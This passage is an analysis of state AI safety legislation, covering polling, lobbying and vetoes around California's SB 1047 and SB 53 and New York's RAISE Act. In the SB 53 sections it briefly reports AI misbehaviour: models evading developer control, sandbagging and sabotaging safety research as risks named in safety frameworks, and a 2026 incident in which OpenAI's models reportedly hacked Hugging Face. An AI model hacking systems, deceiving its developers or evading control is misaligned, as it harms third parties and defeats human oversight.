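| Subject | California Chamber of Commerce | AIPI and Dean Ball |
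|---|---|---|
| What the bill requires | Obeying "orders from state bureaucrats" | "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" |
| Whom it affects | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| The state's role | An agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | "a new state board to regulate these AI models" |
| Enforcement | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | The attorney general may "bring civil actions for violations" |
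| Argument in favour | None | Dangerous uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Companies may leave and take jobs with them | Power may become concentrated in the AI industry, and open-source AI may suffer |

The Chamber's question about SB 1047 did not mention safety. Respondents who had not heard of the bill could not have learned from the question what the fines were for or what danger the bill addressed.

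Some of its phrases have a basis in the bill. A fine could reach tens of millions of dollars for a repeated violation or a very expensive model, and the version then before the Assembly would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. "Small startup companies" is much harder to defend, because few small companies spend $100 million on computing for a single model. Under the final text, developers would have faced penalties for breaking the bill's own requirements, not for ignoring officials' orders.

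Just before asking about the bill, the Chamber told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry. This also gave respondents a reason to dislike anything that might drive companies away. Every respondent saw both this introduction and the question on the bill, so their effects can't be separated.

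The joint question also has weaknesses. It did not mention the $100 million threshold or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its opposing argument was about centralised power and open-source software, which matter a lot to specialists like Ball but perhaps less to most voters. When the same poll asked respondents which worried them more, 54% chose malicious use of AI and 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies. The question also omitted the threat to jobs, which the Chamber evidently considered its best argument. The 62% therefore measures how the bill fared against a serious objection, but probably not the one most likely to succeed in an advertising campaign.

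The Chamber's question works better as a test of such a campaign. After hearing one side's case, only 11% strongly supported the bill and 21% strongly opposed it, which suggests that many people who liked the idea were not firmly attached to it. Even then, opponents were not a majority.

Wording had a similar effect on answers about whether the state should act at all. When the Chamber asked which level of government could best address policies for safe AI, 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. Many voters probably prefer a national law but do not want the state to wait indefinitely for one.

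### Arguments and endorsers in the joint poll

After the first question, the joint poll gave respondents more arguments and asked which side they agreed with. The opponents now also argued that lawmakers should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government. Fifty-four percent agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. The pollsters then named prominent people and groups on each side, with a short case for each, and the split became 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15.

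This does not necessarily mean that 14% of voters stopped supporting the bill, because nobody asked them again whether they supported it. Someone can think that opponents have the better argument about federal responsibility and still want the governor to sign. The first question also included arguments from both sides, so it did not measure what voters thought before hearing them.

But the change in the type of question doesn't explain the decline very well. AIPI's own two polls also asked about the bill and then about the arguments, and the supporters' lead grew from 39 points to 41 in July and from 40 to 54 in August. In those polls, the opponents' case included an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering". Ball helped write the case against the bill in September, and it did better. The samples were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to think that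 AIPI's earlier questions had made the opponents' case sound weaker than necessary.

When the names of endorsers on each side appeared, agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, going from 46% to 47%. The best-known opponents were two Democrats, the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, while the supporters included Elon Musk. Democrats may have been influenced by politicians they trusted, although the supporters also included a large service workers' union and most of the legislature. Changes of this size are less certain within one party's voters than in the full sample. If the pattern is real, opposition from prominent Democrats could weaken support for the bill among a Democratic governor's own voters.

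### How each side used its polls

The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter just before the legislature's final votes. It did not publish the full questionnaire until later that day, according to The American Prospect. Wiener called the question the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described a bill nobody had written. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that the Chamber's question was badly biased and that AIPI's wording was much fairer.

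Denise Davis, responding for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and pointed to the bill's financial penalties. Her answer is fair on the size of the fines but does not explain why respondents heard nothing about safety testing. Rosenblatt, who conducted the poll, did not comment before the article appeared.

Supporters also used polls selectively. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) presented AIPI's July figures as "broad and overwhelming support", but 59% of respondents in that poll supported the bill and more than a fifth were not sure. AIPI's *New Poll* announced that 64% of technology workers wanted Newsom to sign, but those workers can have been only part of the sample of 1,000. AIPI based its September headline on the first question, where supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1. The ratio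 was about 1.5 to 1 on the later question that mentioned the endorsers.

AIPI used its August poll to oppose amendments Anthropic had proposed to the bill, asking voters about several of the points in dispute. Sixty-nine percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17% preferred Anthropic's approach of holding companies liable only afterwards. Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 51% opposed letting companies black out parts of their published protocols.

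Wiener amended the bill ten days after the poll closed. As Bustamante records in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener removed both the division and the penalty for perjury in response to industry advice. The final text also allows developers to black out trade secrets. But it protects contractors as well as employees who report a danger, even if their company has broken no law. In the poll, 69% had preferred this to narrower protection.

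On these points, industry advice seems to have had more influence where public support was weaker. The division was the least popular part of the bill in AIPI's July poll, with 53% in favour, compared with 74% for safety measures in general. These are too few cases to establish a rule, and Wiener may have given up whatever he thought least important.

### Lobbying and votes

Opponents began lobbying Governor Newsom before the legislature had finished with the bill. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and would discourage open-source AI. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) followed on 28 August with a letter in which eight technology and business groups called the harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". After the bill passed,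 the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, and the requirement to be able to shut models down.

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists OpenAI as a supporter, apparently by mistake. According to The American Prospect, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended during the pandemic. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, lobbied formally in California for the first time and hired someone else with close ties to the governor.

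Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked for a veto. Lovely calculated that three of them, whose districts include parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies and their staff. These donations are weak evidence of influence, because they cover whole careers and a representative of Silicon Valley would hear from the industry anyway. The members of Congress had no vote on SB 1047, but their request made a veto politically easier for a Democratic governor.

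The bill's three co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. More than 100 organisations and companies endorsed it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Musk announced his support two days before the Assembly vote. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not formally endorse it. In September more than 4,000 people called the governor's office to ask him to sign the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters.

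The legislature sided with the supporters in each vote. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown during a summer of intense lobbying, but yes votes fell by only two. Much of the added opposition may have come from senators who abstained in May.

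These votes match majority opinion in most of the polls, but that doesn't show that the polls influenced anyone. Democrats controlled both chambers, and many may have supported the bill on its merits or out of loyalty to Wiener. Voters also did not threaten much punishment. In AIPI's July poll, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

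### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill would impose strict standards on a large model used for "even the most basic functions". He wanted the law to consider where companies used AI, for instance in critical decisions or with sensitive data, and to be based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

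Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" as long as Congress did nothing.

Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms could be true, since a law can burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. But a bill that met both objections would have had to cover many more companies, including the small ones that its opponents said they wanted to protect. Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while the legislature could still amend the bill.

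### Did opinion or lobbying weigh with him?

Newsom's veto message does not mention polls or public demand for the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 52% of Californians wanted him to sign it, 14% wanted a veto, and the rest were unsure. He risked little by vetoing it, because he was in his second and last term and few voters were likely to judge him on frontier AI.

Public opinion may have influenced somewhat how Newsom explained the veto. He endorsed safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. A politician who knew that AI safety was popular would have good reason to voice support for it while vetoing a bill, but so would one who sincerely favoured a different kind of regulation. His motive can't be determined from the veto message.

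The evidence that lobbying influenced the veto is stronger, though circumstantial. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry, some of whose lobbyists had personal access to Newsom. His remarks on 17 September resembled what the industry had been telling him. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he warned of a chilling effect on AI development and said of California's position in the industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". The law firm Covington & Burling notes that he was especially concerned about the open-source community, a main theme of the letters against the bill.

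Newsom made these remarks at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, in a conversation with its chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Given these ties to the industry, he may have shared its view before anyone lobbied him. California also depends on technology companies for jobs and investment, which gave him a reason to worry about the bill even without lobbying.

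Newsom's veto message overlaps only partly with the industry's case. Both include the innovation argument and the demand for evidence. But his main objection, that the bill ignored smaller models, was not a central complaint in the business groups' letters, and he openly disagreed with those who wanted to leave the matter to Washington. These differences suggest that he wasn't simply repeating the lobbyists' case, though he may have picked reasons that would sound better to the public than the interests of large companies.

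Both sides attributed the veto to pressure. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, blamed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, an opponent, thanked the experts, engineers and activists who had fought the bill. Campaigners often blame money when they lose and credit their own work when they win, so neither statement is good evidence of what changed Newsom's mind, or whether anything did. Records of his meetings and his staff's analysis of the bill would be better evidence.

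Support of around 60% in the fairest poll, together with large majorities in the legislature, was not enough to get the bill signed. The lawmakers and the governor faced the same public opinion and many of the same lobbyists but decided differently. The lobbying may have been more effective with Newsom because lobbyists had only one person left to persuade. It is equally possible that he had never liked the bill.

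The legislature did not override Newsom's veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, six short of the two-thirds needed to override. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill the following year.

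## California's SB 53: a disclosure law the governor signed

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new bill would not have kept any model off the market or made developers liable for harm. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed its subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute was a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, almost three weeks before Newsom's expert group published its final report. Wiener later based the bill's disclosure rules on that report, so the vote is weak evidence that senators agreed on them.

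### Why the experts favoured disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop workable safeguards based on evidence about what frontier models can do. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047, but according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations mostly mirrored it, except that they hardly dealt with legal liability.

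The group published its report on 17 June without endorsing any bill. It recommended that developers disclose the risks of their models, what they do to reduce those risks, and how the two are connected. Developers would have to report serious incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The group also favoured outside evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers. It advised legislators to start from marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with, say, a search engine.

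The report's main argument for disclosure was that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If developers shared their risk assessments, officials and outside experts could judge the danger. The group expected this to improve oversight without stifling innovation. Disclosure also suits a legislature that does not yet know enough to set technical standards.

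Companies can leave awkward facts out of their own reports. The group's motto was "trust but verify", and it also recommended outside checks, but the final law does not follow that advice.

### The duties step by step

As enacted, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

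The law sets these duties:

1. A large frontier developer publishes a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
2. Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, or earlier. This contains basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large frontier developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
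3. A large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own.
4. Every frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
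5. No frontier developer may punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large ones must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden matters because employers can usually find another reason for a dismissal.

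The penalties are much weaker. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### Thirteen late changes

In July the Assembly committee had strengthened the bill. It added yearly independent audits, to start in 2030 so that enough auditors would be available, and the $100 million revenue threshold. By 5 September the audits were gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill. The main ones were these:

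| Subject | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if someone dies or suffers injury |
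| Loss of control of a model | Includes cases with only financial damage | Only if someone dies or suffers injury |
| Updating the definition of who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by a state department |

The amendments also overrode local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

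Some late changes made the bill stricter for developers. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered that number to 50. Raising the revenue threshold lightened the duties of companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but companies below $100 million, which the July version would have exempted, now had to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

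The committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns" without naming anyone, so it is hard to establish who asked for each one. The best evidence is a joint letter the committee quotes, in which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet welcomed less detail in the safety framework and summaries in the transparency reports. The three groups had probably asked for both changes.

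The link is weaker for other changes. The groups thought SB 53 should not give one industry its own whistleblower law, and they worried about trade secrets and security. Removing contractors and keeping internal assessments confidential partly met those concerns. The groups still called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, so they presumably welcomed the cut from $10 million. Their letter responded to the amended bill, so it is not evidence of who wanted the audits removed.

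These groups objected to the higher revenue threshold. They argued that the law should select models by risk, whatever the size of the developer, and cited the working group's warning about small companies such as DeepSeek. A year earlier, the California Chamber had presented SB 1047 in its poll as a threat to "small startup companies". The Chamber had opposed the 2024 bill as a burden on small developers and now objected that the 2025 bill spared them, though the two positions are compatible if the aim is to regulate only dangerous models.

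The legislature also turned down the trade groups' requests for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and a statement that developers are not responsible for models others have substantially modified.

Newsom's office also took part in the negotiations. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanks the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so he could ask for a lot, and he may have requested some of the changes that look like concessions to the industry.

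In the weeks before it passed, SB 53 lost two popular provisions, whistleblower protection for contractors and outside checks on AI companies. Most Californians polled in August 2024 had preferred whistleblower protection that included contractors, and national polls usually find large majorities for outside checks. In 2024, by contrast, Wiener had given up mainly the less popular parts of his bill.

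### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the amended bill and was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. Its letter to the committee praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The company preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. Its main argument was that, without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. It pointed to its own safety policy and model reports as examples of what the bill would require (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Compliance would therefore require little new work from Anthropic, while competitors would have to meet the same standard.

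On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. Companies have reason to complain if several governments demand similar documents in different formats, but accepting the proposal would have removed the public disclosure that SB 53 was mainly about. The EU code does not oblige developers to publish their frameworks in full, and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, points out that the EU's law has them disclose their safety plans privately to an agency.

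The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI wanted fewer bills rather than consistent rules, because it had never set out principles for federal regulation.

Lehane's request had little effect, if any. The law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident reporting rules if the Office of Emergency Services has designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. It offers no such option for the EU code or for the law's other duties.

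Meta, which had not signed the EU code, launched a super PAC called Meta California in August, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. Legislators could expect both to spend money against AI regulation. That may have worried some of them, but the super PACs do not show what Meta or Andreessen Horowitz wanted changed in SB 53. Not all investors opposed the bill. The chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, praised it after it passed.

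The nine organisations that the committee lists as opposed or opposed unless amended are all business or trade groups. The list does not include Meta, OpenAI or any investment firm. According to Transformer, the industry lobbied mostly in private in Wiener's office, complaining of needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Trade groups can raise such objections for members that would rather not oppose a safety bill under their own names.

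Narrowing the bill seems to have won hardly any extra votes. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047 in 2024. Sources differ on the Assembly count. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives 45 to 7, while Plural Policy lists 59 votes in favour in what appears to be the floor vote. The margin was large by either count, as it had been in 2024. The main difference between the two years was that the governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

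### What the Carnegie survey asked

YouGov surveyed 1,601 California adults in English or Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while the Assembly was working on SB 53. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The sample included 101 extra people who had attended community college. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. The margin of error is 3.4 points.

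Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed, 57% strongly, that the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. The question combines two demands, and SB 53 requires a published plan but does not prescribe any tests, so a respondent who cared mainly about testing might find the law disappointing.

Support for whistleblower protection was 79%, with 8% opposed and hardly any difference between the parties. But the question was about employees who report that their company is using AI in ways that violate the law. California already protected workers who report legal violations to the authorities. SB 53 added protection for warnings about catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law, which the survey question did not cover.

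CalCompute was the only part of SB 53 that the survey described in nearly the bill's own words. It got 45% support, and a plurality of Republicans opposed it, so the bill's popularity doesn't mean that every provision is popular.

Klaus and colleagues report no question about SB 53 itself. The polling that Transformer mentioned as a reason for Newsom to sign was about whether Democrats trusted AI developers to regulate themselves, not about the bill.

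Asked which AI risks worried them most, 72% of respondents chose privacy, 61% cybersecurity harms and 56% loss of human control. Only 38% chose help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had helped write a poll about it, thought the bill might be worth passing, but he told Transformer he doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more. The survey partly supports his doubt, though the law also covers cyberattacks and loss of control, each of which worried most respondents.

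Omidyar Network funded the survey, and Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's working group, headed the publisher's parent organisation. These ties don't invalidate the results, and the researchers say they alone decided on the questions and methods. However, the reported questions about safety tests and whistleblowers included no arguments against such rules, so the figures show first reactions. Carnegie published the results on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed the bill, too late to put public pressure on him.

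### Newsom's reasons

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the law as the result of the expert report he had requested. He wrote that it would help the state respond to critical safety incidents and offer a model for other governments while the United States had no national AI safety standards. He also praised the option of following federal incident reporting rules and asked the legislature to align state law with any future federal standards that were at least as protective. His press release added that the law protected the public while allowing the industry to thrive.

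The governor's main objection to SB 1047 was that a law aimed at the largest models might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53 doesn't solve that problem, because it uses the same computing threshold and reserves its full duties for the largest companies. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

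Newsom could reasonably answer that the objection matters less for a disclosure law. He had complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards even to basic uses of large models, and publishing a safety framework barely restricts those uses. But if smaller models had been his decisive concern in 2024, he would probably have insisted on covering more of them in 2025. The lighter duties, the experts' backing and the milder opposition more likely persuaded him.

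Transformer suggested that signing SB 53 could help Newsom stand out as a critic of large technology companies if he ran for president in 2028. Jim Steyer, the founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought Newsom's need for the industry's money discouraged him from signing. Ball put the chance that Newsom would sign by the end of September at roughly 75%.

Neither the signing message nor the press release mentions polls, although both refer to public confidence or trust in AI. Polls had also found majority support for SB 1047, except for one its opponents released, so popularity alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. Public support may have encouraged Wiener to try again and made it awkward for Newsom to reject a second, milder bill. The clearest differences between the two bills were that SB 53 required less of developers and met less vocal resistance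 from them.

### Compliance since January 2026

The law took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came the following month. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without these safeguards.

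OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

Before SB 53, this would have been a dispute about a voluntary promise, but the attorney general can now sue a company for not following its own framework. OpenAI could still cite the ambiguous wording in its defence. Companies may respond to such cases by writing looser frameworks, which the law would allow as long as they published and explained the changes.

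Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary is not due until January 2027.

The narrower definition of an incident may also keep serious events out of those summaries. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The July 2025 version of the bill would have counted loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it caused financial damage. Under the final law, a hack that injures nobody and does no catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

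State officials can also use older laws. Several attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI after an AI security breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They argued that the company might have violated consumer protection, data privacy and other laws.

In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against it. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the company might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also benefit from rules that made it harder for competitors to catch up. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI also had reason to show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. By then California legislators were again considering the outside audits they had dropped from SB 53.

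## New York's RAISE Act: broad support and a rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53 in California. The New York bill was stricter because it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A poll released three days before the vote put public support for the bill at 84%. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace its text with a law based largely on California's.

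### The bill as passed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Leading AI companies had promised, both to the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to write safety plans and test their models. Bores told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the companies had not kept those promises and that his bill required less than they had offered.

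New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the text that passed. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model that commits a serious crime without meaningful human involvement. Before deploying a model, a developer had to do three things:

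1. It had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a copy with sensitive details blacked out, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.
2. It had to keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.
3. It had to put appropriate safeguards in place.

A developer could not deploy a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except to develop or test models or to comply with the law. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, about the same as under SB 1047.

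The bill did not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, so Hochul cannot have removed either provision. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* reported that the protocols would undergo a third-party review, but the text that passed does not require one.

IAPP describes the Senate vote as nearly unanimous. Longterm Wiki's online reference page *S6953B / A6453B* lists the votes as 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. If those counts are right, both chambers passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

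Hochul nevertheless had a strong bargaining position because she controlled when the bill reached her. By custom, New York's legislature sends the governor a bill only when the governor asks for it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains, and governors often leave controversial bills until December. The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after it passed. It would have died without her signature by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators who refused her changes therefore risked getting no law.

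### The Beacon Research poll

The 84% figure comes from a Beacon Research poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted online from 15 to 20 May 2025. The firm's head, Matthew Shelter, presented the results on 9 June in *NEW POLL: 84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act*, an article on the political news site Empire Report. Eight percent opposed the bill. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among voters without a party.

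Shelter does not say who commissioned the poll or who paid to publish his article, which is labeled "sponsored content". He has long worked for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, who were about to vote on the bill, and he addresses much of the article to legislators.

He does not give the wording of the question either, or mention any opposing argument. He writes that the bill would "keep New Yorkers safe" by making companies test for catastrophic risks, such as disruptions to the power grid, before releasing their products. The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* describes the bill in almost identical sentences, so the petitioners probably copied Shelter or both used the same campaign material. If respondents heard this description too, they were told what the bill was supposed to prevent but not its possible drawbacks.

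The breakdown by race is hard to reconcile with the total. Shelter reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. Suppose that white voters made up 60% of the sample and Black and Hispanic voters 15% each. For the total to be 84%, support among the remaining 10% of respondents would have to be x, where

(0.60 × 90%) + (0.15 × 97%) + (0.15 × 79%) + (0.10 × x) = 84%

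and x is 36%. No other group in the article comes anywhere near so low a figure. The actual shares may have been different, but some of the published numbers are probably wrong, or Beacon calculated them in different ways.

Many supporters seem to have had no firm view of what the bill would do. Only 60% of respondents believed it would make families safer, so at least 24% supported it without being convinced of its main benefit.

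Shelter also writes that Hochul's approval had "jumped" to 54%, with 41% disapproving, and the article's headline uses the word "surges", but he gives no earlier figure. He credits her recovery partly to an agenda of safety, stability and economic fairness, and presents the RAISE Act as another popular measure she could help deliver. But Beacon measured her approval before the legislature passed the bill and before she took a position on it. Shelter describes no question linking the two, so the poll contains no evidence that signing the bill would make her more popular.

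The poll's closest question was about candidates in general. Sixty-four percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, and 4% said less likely. When AIPI asked a similar question about California's SB 1047 a year earlier, the figures were 38% and 16%. Voters in two Democratic states are unlikely to differ that much, so the wording probably explains much of the gap.

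WAMC's *New Yorkers like some of Hochul's policies* (2025) reported on a Siena College poll on the last day of Beacon's survey. Siena, which had no stake in the bill, found that 82% of voters supported making it easy to cancel subscriptions. Support above 80% is evidently not unusual for a consumer protection that sounds sensible and requires nothing of the respondent. Siena also found voters unenthusiastic about a second term for Hochul, which doesn't rule out 54% approval but fits poorly with a surge.

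New Yorkers were much more divided about AI itself. Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* found that 43% thought its disadvantages were too great, while 37% took the opposite view. The institute reports a margin of error of 3.6 points, or about 6.4 points for the difference between the two groups, so they may have been equally large. People who like AI can still want companies to test it, but New Yorkers do not seem eager to restrict the industry.

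Opponents of the RAISE Act do not seem to have published their own poll, unlike the California Chamber of Commerce, which published one in 2024. Neither Beacon nor Siena asked voters to choose between the bill and a law like California's, the choice Hochul later put to the legislature. A majority of New Yorkers probably did like the idea of the bill, since national polls also point to support, but the 84% figure deserves little weight.

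### What the opponents argued and spent

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told WXXI News that it did not object to state regulation as such. Its president, Julie Samuels, wanted rules for specific uses of AI, such as health care decisions, rather than for models in general. She feared that the bill would discourage companies from developing AI in New York. Newsom had made a similar argument about specific uses when he vetoed SB 1047.

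The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, argued in a letter to legislative leaders that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. It expected the bill to hinder open-source development and lead companies to withhold advanced models from New York. It also complained that the bill would create "busy work" without setting clear standards for a satisfactory protocol.

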